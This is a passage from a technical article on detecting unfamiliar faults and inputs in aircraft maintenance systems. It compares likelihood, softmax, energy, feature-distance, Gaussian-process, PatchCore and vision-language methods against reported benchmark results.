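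Results on military vehicles were mixed as well. In a project for the US Office of Naval Research, Thurston, McConky and colleagues tried autoencoders on Army trucks (*Feasibility of Diagnostics, Prognostics and Hybrid Prognostics across Multiple Platforms*, 2019). The method detected a fault in the transmission controls but was not sensitive enough to identify failed fuel injectors. For engine replacements, they had too little data around the fault to build a model.

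### When unfamiliar data look more probable

Deep generative models offer another kind of score: an estimate of the probability density p(x), which should be low for unusual records. One type, the normalizing flow, uses a reversible network f to turn complicated data into a simple distribution, usually a normal one. The density then follows from

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_z is the simple density and the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x.

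Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this score can fail badly. They trained a flow on photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles scored 3.46, and the house numbers scored 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means the flow gave a typical house number a likelihood about 2^3,300 times higher than a typical photograph. The same happened with two other types of generative model. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give photographs of animals and vehicles a higher likelihood.

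The reason is that likelihood depends on how varied the new data are as well as on how well they match the training data. If new data come from a distribution q, their average log-likelihood under the model is

−H(q) − KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of q, which is low for data with little variety, and KL(q‖p) measures the mismatch between q and the model p. Low entropy can outweigh a large mismatch. House numbers vary less than the photographs. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as particularly common when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data.

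The same thing can happen with flight records. Suppose the 40 indicators are standardised, independent and normally distributed. The density is highest when every indicator is average, but a healthy flight is almost never near that point, because its squared distance from the average is typically about 40. If a software error replaced all 40 readings with their averages, the false record would have a density about 485 million (e²⁰) times that of a typical healthy flight. A detector that flags only low densities would accept it, as would a Mahalanobis limit that flags only large distances.

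One correction is to check whether the likelihood is usual rather than high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) compares the likelihood of new data with the range found in familiar data, and flags values that are too high as well as too low. This method detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. In the flight example, only 0.1% of healthy flights have a squared distance below 17.9, so a lower limit of 17.9 would catch the false record. A fault that produces a usual likelihood would still go undetected.

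*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends reducing the number of dimensions first and comparing the deep model with a normal distribution that has a full covariance matrix. For a table of 40 indicators, that amounts to comparing the deep model with the Mahalanobis distance. There is little reason to use the deep model unless it detects more faults than the Mahalanobis distance at the same false-alarm rate.

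### Pretrained models for time series

A small fleet has limited data, so engineers might want a model that has already learned from other sources. MOMENT, Chronos and TimesFM are large networks trained on time series from many fields, which engineers can apply to a new machine without further training.

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, August 2026) compared time-series foundation models with small models fitted to data from the monitored machines. One task was to recognise the last 30 flights before failure in 100 simulated jet engines. A small autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.957 and an isolation forest 0.952, while MOMENT, a foundation model, had 0.731. On recordings of factory pumps, a one-class support vector machine scored 0.694 and MOMENT 0.550.

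The small models needed little data. For each test on the engines, they learned from 512 healthy sequences of 30 flights. The invented fleet would produce that many overlapping sequences in about two months. Pretraining on other time series does not supply the recorded failures that old fleets lack.

The exception was forecasting, where TimesFM was the most accurate model on electricity data from 12 buildings, using only the previous 48 hourly readings. It also had a slightly higher AUROC for artificial faults than the best fitted model (0.724 against 0.704), but the fitted model was marginally ahead on a measure that gives more weight to precision. In the engine test, MOMENT took 13 milliseconds per sequence, about 45 times as long as the small autoencoder. That would hardly matter for the invented fleet, because processing one sequence per flight would take less than four minutes of computing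 a year.

A model that forecasts well can still be poor at detecting faults. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) applied TimesFM to 51 channels of data from a water treatment plant. The forecast error rose sharply when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but was close to zero in between, because the model predicted abnormal behaviour accurately once the previous 100 readings all came from the abnormal period.

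The team also fed the network's internal representations into an isolation forest. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.48, compared with 0.83 for the reconstruction error from principal component analysis. Scores on this kind of benchmark should be interpreted cautiously, but the gap is large. Principal component analysis, the simpler method, compares every reading with a fixed description of normal, so a lasting fault continues to look abnormal.

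*ChronosAD* (2026) uses Chronos to extract features and adds a purpose-built network to pick out patterns over time. Uray and colleagues report that it performed strongly across many benchmarks, a more favourable result than their own. They suggest that the choice of pretrained model, test data or detector could explain the difference, but they have not tested which.

In an old fleet, a pretrained forecaster is probably most useful for detecting sudden changes where there is little history, such as after a technician fits a new type of sensor. If vibration jumps from 4 to 7 mm/s, the forecast error should be large at first and then disappear as the model adapts. The maintenance system should therefore keep the first alarm open until someone has explained the jump, even if later flights score as normal.

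## Recognising inputs that a trained model cannot handle

A fault detector can flag a flight without identifying the fault. A classifier then identifies it, but a classifier with three classes assigns every input to one of them, so it will mislabel a cracked gear tooth if none of the three covers that fault. An input check should withhold that label before a mechanic acts on it. The checks that need the least extra computation reuse numbers that the classifier already computes.

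### Scores from the classifier's outputs

Suppose the invented fleet's classifier is a neural network. It turns the 40 indicators into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and uses these to compute one raw output, or logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits f₁, f₂ and f₃ into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a score in 2016, is the largest of the three probabilities. The check rejects a flight if this probability is too low.

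Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 6 from every logit would leave them unchanged, so a flight that resembles no class very much can get as high a probability as one that closely resembles a known fault. The energy score, which dates from 2020, keeps the overall level of the logits:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The check rejects a flight if its energy is too high. When one logit is much larger than the others, the energy is close to minus that logit.

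The table shows three invented flights, with the logits listed in the order unbalanced shaft, worn bearing, healthy. The training data include unbalanced shafts but no cracked gear teeth or bent shafts.

| Flight | Logits | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced shaft | (14, 2, 1) | 99.999% | −14 |
| Cracked gear tooth | (8, 1, 0) | 99.88% | −8 |
| Bent shaft | (15, 2, 1) | 99.9997% | −15 |

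The classifier gives the first two flights the same label, each with a probability above 99.8%. A limit of 99.9% would separate them, but it would also reject some familiar flights. For example, an unbalanced shaft on an engine with slight bearing wear might produce logits of (14, 8, 1). Its highest probability would be 99.75%, lower than the gear tooth's, but its energy would still be −14. An energy limit of −11 would therefore accept both familiar flights and reject the gear tooth.

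Both scores miss the bent shaft. Like an unbalanced shaft, it shakes the engine once per turn. If the shaking is strong, the logit for "unbalanced shaft" is higher than for a shaft that really is unbalanced, and the flight looks more familiar than one with that fault. A bent shaft often also shakes the engine along its axis, but the classifier can separate its three classes without using axial vibration, so the logits may not reflect it.

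Li and colleagues measured how often such scores fail on photographs, using 14 networks trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, maximum softmax probability detected an average of 33.5% of OOD images. Energy and two similar scores averaged below 40%. With ResNet-50, a common network, energy detected 41% of pictures of textures, compared with 34% for softmax probability, but both detected only about 22% of pictures of new kinds of object.

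The results were worse for text. A language model classified familiar sentence pairs with 96% accuracy, but at the same 5% false-alarm rate, the scores detected no more than 5% of the pairs from a collection based on image captions, no better than flagging pairs at random.

### Distance in learned features

Another kind of score uses the features from which the network computes its logits. Engineers run the training flights through the network and calculate the average features μ_c for each class c, along with a covariance matrix that all the classes share. For a new flight with features h(x), the score is

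s(x) = min over c of D²(h(x), μ_c),

where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. A flight scores high only if it is far from every class.

Suppose the network has two uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within every class. Healthy flights centre on (0, 0), flights with unbalanced shafts on (10, 0) and flights with worn bearings on (0, 10). If the gear-tooth flight falls at (6, 0), its squared distances from the three centres are 36, 16 and 136. Its score is the smallest of these, 16, which is above the limit of 13.8 that at most 0.1% of familiar flights exceed. Feature distance can also detect extreme values that energy does not. If a faulty sensor put the first feature at 30 and left the second at 0, the energy would probably be very low, making the flight look familiar, but the distance score would be 400.

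The bent shaft might fall at (11, 0), where it scores 1 and passes. Li and colleagues produced this kind of failure with photographs. They trained a network to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because the differences between dogs and cats had not helped the network separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

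### The argument that these scores answer the wrong question

According to Li and colleagues, logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label is correct, and feature distance measures whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a new process.

A model can be confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. One network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Predictions can also be uncertain for familiar inputs, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Logit scores were poor at separating these from photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In the invented fleet, a half-worn bearing would be hard to tell from an unfamiliar input for the same reason.

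To measure how much of the error came from the features, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real input check would not have the OOD images in advance, so this served as an upper limit on performance. Even with the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error on the new classes was more than 5%. The researchers call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear rule might separate some features that a linear one cannot. But that rule would also need examples of the OOD images.

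Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. When the researchers used the OOD images to choose the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the best combinations for one set of OOD images made detection worse on others. The Gnat wing experiments had the same problem.

The argument is convincing for checks that use only the classifier, but weaker against a separate detector that works on the original 40 indicators. If one of those indicators records axial vibration, the flight record still contains evidence of the bent shaft, even though the classifier's features no longer do. A nearest-neighbour detector could find that evidence, provided its reference data include the known faults as well as healthy flights. It makes sense to run such a detector alongside the classifier rather than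 rely on softmax probability or energy alone.

### Ensembles, example outliers and larger models

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the classifier itself more useful as an input check. One is to train an ensemble, which is a set of networks that differ in their random starting values. If the networks give different answers, the training data probably do not settle the question. A common measure of their disagreement is

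I = H(average of p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k.

H is the entropy of a set of probabilities. It is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all the classes are equally likely.

Suppose three networks process a half-worn bearing, and each gives probabilities of 0.5 for "healthy" and 0.5 for "worn bearing". The entropy of their averaged probabilities and the average of their individual entropies are both 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. For the gear tooth, each network might give a probability of 1 to a different class. The averaged probabilities are then 1/3 each, with an entropy of log 3, or 1.10, while each network's entropy is zero. The disagreement is 1.10, the maximum. An ensemble can therefore distinguish an ambiguous flight from one for which the networks' learned rules give different answers. If all three networks give "unbalanced shaft" a probability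 of 1 for the bent shaft, however, the disagreement is zero and the flight passes.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement between the networks reflects a shortage of training data. With unlimited data from known classes, the networks would agree everywhere, even on inputs from unknown classes. When they tested a related method, which represents the uncertainty in a network's final layer, detection became worse as the training data grew. The objection matters less for an old fleet, because a classifier that gains only about 50 abnormal flights a year will remain short of training data for some time. But with so few examples, the networks may also disagree about familiar faults, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

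Outlier exposure takes a different approach and adds examples of strange inputs to the training. The network learns to give the correct label to ordinary records and equal probabilities to the outliers. The quantity that training minimises is

L = average of CE(y, p(x)) over ordinary records + α × average of CE(u, p(x′)) over outliers,

where CE is the cross-entropy, −Σ target_k log p_k, y is the correct label, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the outliers. With three classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 costs 3.08, while equal probabilities cost 1.10, the minimum. Training therefore pushes the network towards uncertainty on anything that resembles the outliers.

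Engineers for the invented fleet could make outliers by changing the units in healthy records, freezing a sensor's reading or swapping two sensors. Training on these outliers should make the network better at rejecting data-handling errors, but probably not much better at rejecting records of cracked gear teeth, which the outliers do not resemble.

In a test on images of ten kinds of object, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection of most unfamiliar images, but not of handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as blurred or noisy images. The maintenance equivalent would be a classifier that has low confidence in its labels for every flight from a hot airfield, including flights it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

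Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class, but it was not accurate for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. An extra class for the fleet's classifier could be worthwhile if engineers had records of cracked gear teeth from a test rig, but it would offer little protection against a fault that looked more like a worn bearing than anything recorded on the rig.

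Combining feature distance with softmax probability helped on images of textures but gave no consistent gain elsewhere. Larger networks and more varied pretraining helped generally, because they produced features beyond those needed to distinguish the original classes. However, performance on new kinds of object improved slowly, and few fleets have engine data on a scale comparable to the internet data used for pretraining.

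### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliarity

The criticism assumes that an input check should identify OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues (2023) argue that a monitor should instead predict the model's errors. Suppose the invented fleet makes 1,000 flights from a hot airfield and the classifier labels 970 of them correctly. A perfect OOD detector would reject all 1,000, including the 970 with correct labels, while a perfect error predictor would reject only the other 30. The error predictor would also reject familiar flights with wrong labels, such as an early case of bearing wear that the classifier labelled "healthy".

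On this view, uncertainty about a half-worn bearing is a good reason to withhold the label, even though the flight is familiar. That answers part of the objection to softmax probability and ensembles. It does not help with the bent shaft, because every label the classifier can give is wrong and the probability is still above 99.99%. Engineers also need known classifier errors to build and test an error predictor, and these are scarce when a fleet has few confirmed faults.

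*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, even though earlier theory was very pessimistic. A check that catches a third of unfamiliar inputs is worth having if it needs almost no resources and people do not treat a pass as proof that the label is right.

### When OOD detection can be learned

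*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. It also identifies a condition that OOD detection must meet to be learnable. The paper uses the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) definition of learning. Roughly, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, will with high probability find a rule almost as good as the best available one.

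Suppose healthy engines vibrate at 2 to 6 mm/s and an algorithm learns from healthy flights alone. If the unknown fault produces readings of 7 to 9 mm/s, the best rule is to flag everything above 6. If it produces readings between 4.0 and 4.1, the best rule may be to flag that narrow band. The healthy data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the rules, however many healthy flights it learns from.

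Detection becomes easy if engineers can assume that faults never produce readings in the healthy range. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Engineers try to choose good health indicators partly so that faults will produce readings outside the healthy range.

Garov and Chaudhuri relax the requirement from uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough in every case covered by the guarantee, to non-uniform learnability, where the amount can vary from case to case. Several of the negative results then become positive, and the researchers provide algorithms for the learnable cases. The gain for a fleet operator is limited, because a guarantee that some number of flights will be enough is hard to use if nobody can tell whether that number is 15,000 or 15 million.

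### Models that estimate loads from flight data

Many maintenance models output a quantity, such as strain or remaining life, instead of a class. Softmax probability and energy do not apply to them, but checking their inputs is at least as important, because a wrong strain estimate may look plausible and its effects add up over years.

In military load monitoring, for example, engineers need to know the stress on critical parts to calculate fatigue, but strain gauges are difficult to maintain on aircraft in service. They therefore fit gauges to a few aircraft for a limited period and train a model to estimate strain from measurements that every aircraft records. In *Development of a parametric-based indirect aircraft structural usage monitoring system*, Reed (2007) used neural networks to do this for several types of military aircraft. In *Indirect aircraft structural monitoring using artificial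 neural networks*, Reed (2008) applied the method to the wing of the Royal Air Force's Dominie TMk1. Reed concludes in both papers that the technology could provide accurate and cost-effective monitoring.

Once the gauges are gone, nobody can check the model's estimates against measurements. The model may still be in use many years later, after the aircraft have changed mission. Even an ordinary part of a flight can be outside the range of its training data. In the Dominie paper, Reed recommended further work on stresses in the wing on the ground. Lift bends the wings upwards in the air, but their weight bends them downwards on the ground. A network trained only on flying data could therefore give the wrong direction of bending for a taxiing aircraft, without any sign of the error.

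### Gaussian processes and the Tucano trainer

Gibson (2024), in *A Novel Approach to Fatigue*, a doctoral thesis, used a model that supplies its own measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian process estimates strain for a new record from similar training records. A common formula for the similarity of two records is

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the lengthscale, determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The variance of the estimate for a new record x is

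V(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k.

K contains the similarities between all pairs of training records, k contains those between the new record and each training record, σ_n² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is large when the new record is close to training records and falls to zero when it is far from all of them.

With a single training record, σ_f² = 1 and σ_n² = 0.01, the variance at a distance d from that record is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)/1.01. It is 0.01 at the record, 0.64 at one lengthscale away and 0.98 at two, and it never exceeds 1. The estimate returns to the training average as the distance grows, which is dangerous for load monitoring. A model trained only on gentle navigation flights may estimate an ordinary strain for a hard aerobatic turn, and a planner who ignored the high variance would record the most damaging part of the flight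 as harmless.

The variance can also stay low when the strain estimate is wrong, which is a serious weakness. Once the engineers have fixed σ_f, σ_n and ℓ, the formula uses flight measurements but no strain readings. If a repair changes how the wing carries load, the same turn may produce a different strain, but the variance stays low because the flight measurements resemble those in the training data. Gibson warns that estimates may be invalid if the relationship between the measurements and the strain changes. Conversely, an irrelevant measurement that behaves differently in service raises the variance even when the strain estimate is good.

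In the thesis, Gibson tested the method on the Tucano, a military training aircraft. The main study used 84 flights by one aircraft. The model estimated strain near the root of the left wing from airspeed, altitude and acceleration at two points. Gibson trained it on 2,000 readings chosen at random from five flights, then tested it on the 10,000 most damaging readings from each of the 84 flights, including those five.

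The estimates were mostly accurate. The average squared error was below 15.7% of the variance of the measured strain on 82 flights, and below 5% on most of them. (Predicting the average strain every time would score 100%.) But engineers want fatigue damage, which they calculate by splitting the stress history into cycles and adding up

D = Σ n_i/N_i.

Here n_i is the number of cycles at a given stress range, and N_i is the number the material can withstand at that range. Failure is expected when D reaches 1.

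Damage rises steeply with stress. In one of the thesis's illustrations, increasing a 125 MPa stress cycle by 20 MPa raises its damage by 110%, while reducing it by 20 MPa lowers the damage by 58%. Errors of equal size in the two directions therefore don't cancel out. If these two errors were equally common, they would raise the average damage by 26%.

As a result, a small error in strain can accompany a large error in damage. On flight 77, the squared error in strain was only 9.8%, but the model underestimated damage by 36.2%, the worst result of the 84 flights. Its strain estimates were too low at the peaks of many large cycles. On flight 12, the strain estimates were much worse, but stresses were so low that the error had little effect on the damage estimate.

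For each flight, Gibson tried to account for such errors by drawing 10,000 possible strain histories from the Gaussian process and calculating the damage from each history. This gives a range of possible damage instead of a single figure. The draws have to preserve the relationship between neighbouring readings. In one example, taking the upper limit at every peak and the lower limit at every trough, which ignores that relationship, overestimated the damage by 350%.

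The measured damage fell within the range of the 10,000 draws on all 84 flights. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because the extremes of so many draws are far apart. Flight 77, for example, met this test even though the measured damage was in an unlikely part of the range and averaging the draws reduced the underestimate only from 36.2% to 30%. For that flight, the draws missed at least one fluctuation completely, and even the most damaging draw underestimated the largest cycles. A better test would count how often the measured damage falls within, say, the central 95% of the draws.

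The study left out 17 flights by a second Tucano. Testing on those flights would have given some evidence about whether a model trained on one airframe works on another, which an operator of 60 aircraft with different repairs would want to know.

### Distance as a guide to errors in fatigue life

Gaussian-process variance is useful only if distance from the training data predicts error. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025), a study with Airbus Defence and Space, offers some evidence on this. Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the fatigue life of 38 places on the wing of a tactical aircraft flying seven types of mission. One network estimated stresses from flight parameters such as airspeed, altitude and mass, and others estimated damage from those stresses.

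In one type of mission, altitude and some of the masses fell where the data were sparse. The average error in steady-flight stress was 1.12% for this type, compared with 0.60% to 0.79% for the other six. This fits the idea that distance increases error, although the difference is small.

The results for fatigue life were less clear. A separate method for finding test cases unusually far from the training data flagged eight of 121. The flagged cases had an average error of 10.21%, slightly lower than the 11.37% for the whole test set. A few very large errors, up to 425%, inflated the overall average, and the median for the whole set was only 3.60%. Eight cases are too few to settle whether distance alone can predict error, but they give no evidence that it can. The largest errors were mostly in lightly stressed places with estimated lives of more than a million flights, where they have little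 effect on safety.

Ladrón and colleagues also calculated a margin of error directly from the errors on a separate set of cases. For lives between 1,000 and a million flights, a margin of 13.5% covered 95.24% of the test cases, close to the 95% target. This method is closer to predicting errors than to measuring how unfamiliar an input is, and maintenance planners can use it more easily. However, the "true" lives came from conventional engineering calculations, not from cracks on real aircraft. The researchers also chose the training missions separately for each place on the wing, so a mission in the test set for one place was usually in the training set for others. The 13.5% margin therefore applies to missions the fleet already flies, and might not hold if the fleet moved from navigation training to aerobatics.

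## Unfamiliar cases in inspection images and maintenance records

Health indicators cover only what the sensors measure. Inspection photographs and mechanics' notes can contain evidence that a HUMS misses, but dirt, new lighting or an odd abbreviation can look like a new fault.

### Comparing image patches with sound parts

A borescope is a thin camera that mechanics pass into an engine to photograph its blades. Suppose the invented fleet has 250 borescope photographs of sound blades and almost none of damaged ones. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, designed a method called PatchCore for this situation. It works as follows:

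1. A network already trained on everyday photographs turns each image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one small patch. PatchCore uses the middle layers, because the last ones are too specialised in everyday objects, and averages each vector with its neighbours.
2. The program stores the vectors from all the sound images in a memory.
3. It thins the memory by repeatedly keeping the vector farthest from those it has already kept.
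4. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored vector. The largest of these distances is the basis of the image's score:

s = max over patches p of (min over stored vectors m of ‖p − m‖).

The full method also raises the score if the nearest stored vector is itself unusual.

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a version with 784 patches per image. The fleet's 250 photographs would then produce 196,000 vectors, and keeping 1% would leave about 2,000. Thinning by distance preserves rare details. If four stored values are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, a program that starts with 1.0 next keeps 5.0, the farthest value, while a random choice of two would omit 5.0 half the time. That value might represent a part number stamped on a few blades, or it might represent a scratch that nobody noticed in a "sound"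 photograph, in which case the detector would accept similar scratches.

### Lighting, dirt and old repairs

Because one patch can determine the score, a small defect is enough to flag an image, and so is a speck of dirt.

Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, tested a similar nearest-neighbour detector on photographs of bottles. The threshold was set to flag 5% of undamaged bottles, but the detector flagged all of them when random noise was added to the pixels. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that placing new backgrounds behind the objects in a standard test set lowered the scores of popular methods by 1.7 to 16 percentage points.

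Dirt and painted markings can outnumber damage. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) uses 70 drone photographs of wind turbines as test images. They contain 84 labelled areas of dirt and 19 markings, compared with 71 areas of damaged coating and 13 places where small airflow devices had lost teeth. A memory built from clean, unmarked blades would have no close match for any of these, so more than half the alarms could be for dirt or markings.

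Old repairs cause a similar problem. If the memory contains only original aircraft skin, a riveted repair will look abnormal. Adding photographs of repairs stops the alarm, but PatchCore compares each image patch with the whole memory, regardless of location on the part, so rivets would then look normal even where the log shows no repair. A separate memory for each place on each airframe would avoid this, but mechanics would have to photograph each place from nearly the same position every time.

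Noise usually affects many patches of an image and a defect only a few, so Muhamath tried to use this difference to filter out harmless changes. The program subtracts the nearest stored vector from each of an image's 256 patches, splits the differences into a pattern shared by many patches and a remainder concentrated in a few, and scores only the remainder. This cut false alarms on the noisy bottles from 100% to 5%. However, on clean images of four other products, the average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.913, because real defects also contain shared patterns. The filter is therefore worth using only where photographs of sound parts already cause many false alarms.

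### Why high benchmark scores did not carry over

The standard test for these methods has been MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 images of 15 products and materials. PatchCore reached an AUROC of 0.996 on it in 2021, which left later methods little room to improve. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder collection of more than 8,000 images, with transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects and changes in lighting.

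*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) tested a newer method on both collections. INP-Former finds a few typical patterns in each image and uses them to rebuild the image's features, so defects produce large errors. Its AUROC was 0.997 on MVTec AD and 0.634 on MVTec AD 2. Lighting explains only part of the drop, since the AUROC was still 0.682 on images taken in regular lighting. The objects and defects were probably the main difficulty. The method scored 0.52 on metal cans, which is close to guessing.

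The method showed signs of weakness on the first collection too. When Liang and Osorio Rivera set one threshold for all 15 categories, at two standard deviations above the average score of sound images, the method missed 36% of the 250 images with the smallest defects. The headline AUROC did not show this because it averages separate results for each category and so requires no common threshold.

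INP-Former normally uses six patterns per image, which worked well on the older collections, but it located defects better on MVTec AD 2 with only one.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results in its comparison on MVTec AD 2. Its F1 score for marking defective pixels was 57.4% in the training lighting and 54.4% in mixed lighting, compared with 3.7% and 3.4% for PatchCore. Like PatchCore, SuperADD compares patches with a memory of sound examples, so the basic idea still works. The differences include a newer pretrained network, overlapping sections of each image and random changes to the brightness of the training images.

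The gap probably exaggerates PatchCore's weakness, because F1 depends on a single threshold. Liang and Osorio Rivera also report how well each method covers defects across a range of thresholds that mark few sound pixels as defective. On this measure, PatchCore scored 41.9% and INP-Former 37.1%, although PatchCore was given larger images.

SuperADD still often misses very thin scratches on metal. It also has trouble detecting missing parts, such as a piece that has broken off, probably because each patch of the empty space looks normal on its own. This matters for aircraft, where the defect may be a missing fastener.

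Real-IAD is another hard collection, with 151,050 images of 30 kinds of object from five angles, according to *Unsupervised Multi-View Visual Anomaly Detection via Progressive Homography-Guided Alignment* (2025). *SwinAD* (2026) notes that the defects in Real-IAD are often small and resemble the surrounding surfaces. *IMMoE* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.897 for whole images, but an average precision of only 44.4% for marking the defective pixels. *Real-IAD Variety* (2026) is larger, with 198,950 images in 160 categories. An earlier version of that paper (2025) reports that one method's score fell from 86.6 on the original 30 categories to 77.1 on all 160.

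A model built for one set of products may be useless on another. Liang and Osorio Rivera applied an INP-Former model trained on Real-IAD to two other datasets without adapting it, and its AUROC was 0.69 on one and 0.51 on the other. Retraining about 5% of the model on defect-free examples of the new products raised its AUROC to 0.98 and 0.94. If the fleet starts using blades from another maker, engineers should therefore photograph defect-free examples before relying on the detector.

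### Tests on engine blades

In *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on photographs of aircraft engine blades. They trained the detectors on 521 images of undamaged blades. The test images included blades broken by foreign objects, burnt by hot gas, grooved by repeated stress or missing a section. The table gives AUROC for PatchCore and for the researchers' method, MMR, which learns to reconstruct the features of hidden image patches from those of visible patches.

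| Test images | Sound | Defective | PatchCore | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 230 | 459 | 0.752 | 0.856 |
| New background | 93 | 212 | 0.741 | 0.844 |
| New lighting | 75 | 198 | 0.746 | 0.888 |
| New viewpoint | 92 | 280 | 0.601 | 0.799 |

Even in familiar conditions, PatchCore gave a sound blade a higher anomaly score than a defective one in about a quarter of pairs, and this rose to two in five from a new viewpoint. This is a serious limitation for borescope work, because the viewpoint depends on where the camera can enter the engine. The researchers photographed real engine blades and full-size replicas in a simulated setting, so results inside a dirty engine could be worse.

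Detection performance also depends on the type of damage. On the same test images, Muhamath's unfiltered detector had an AUROC of 0.889 for blades broken by foreign objects but only 0.536 for burnt ones.

Detectors trained on labelled defects can also lose accuracy when conditions change. In *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors trained to draw boxes around known kinds of blade damage. They measured mean average precision, which combines precision and detection rate, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one sufficiently. The detectors scored between 86.8% and 92.1% in familiar conditions, but their scores fell by 14 to 22 percentage points under new lighting. New lighting hardly affected PatchCore in the earlier study, so engineers need to test the particular detector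 they plan to use.

Wang and colleagues also built a detector that adapts to new images as it works, which raised its score by 13.7 points under new lighting. It learns partly from its own predictions and discards the uncertain ones. A wrong prediction made with high confidence could still become training data, so a maintenance organisation should keep a fixed copy of the detector for comparison.

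### General vision-language models

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, so a mechanic can ask it about a photograph without first training a detector. *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on MMAD, a set of 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 industrial images. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 74.5% accuracy over seven tasks when given one picture of a defect-free example for comparison. The tasks include naming the object as well as finding and describing defects, so this average is not a defect detection rate.

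The model missed a small defect on the shank of a screw and mistook normal variation in a piece of fruit for a defect. Chen and colleagues reduced such errors by making the model look again. After a first answer, their program picks up to three places to inspect, then takes up to 16 more views by zooming in or out. The model rates the evidence for and against a defect in each view and reconsiders its answer. One clear defect is enough to change "normal" to "abnormal", but changing "abnormal" to "normal" requires a harmless explanation for whatever first looked wrong. The average rose to 81.4%, and the accuracy of locating defects rose by 11.3 percentage points.

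The wording of a mechanic's question can also change a model's answer. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a factory's own equipment, using 410 images and 7,380 open-ended questions. One model correctly described frayed copper wires when asked whether a cable had any defects, but described the same cable as intact when asked to confirm that there were no major defects. Blurred or dark images and fine distinctions also caused errors, and the models often made up answers to questions that could not be answered from the image.

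The best small models still outperformed GPT-5 Nano, a compact commercial model. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better than any of these, but a maintenance team should test them with leading questions as well as neutral ones.

### Finding a new complaint in the maintenance log

Written records change for reasons unrelated to the aircraft. One mechanic in the invented fleet writes "eng vib high in cruise" and another "engine vibration hi crz". A simple way to compare two entries is to count the words they share:

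similarity = shared words / √(n₁n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different words in each. These two entries share no words, so their similarity is 0. After a program expands the abbreviations, they share four words and the similarity is 4/√(5 × 4), or 0.89. Without that step, the second mechanic's entry would look like a new kind of complaint.

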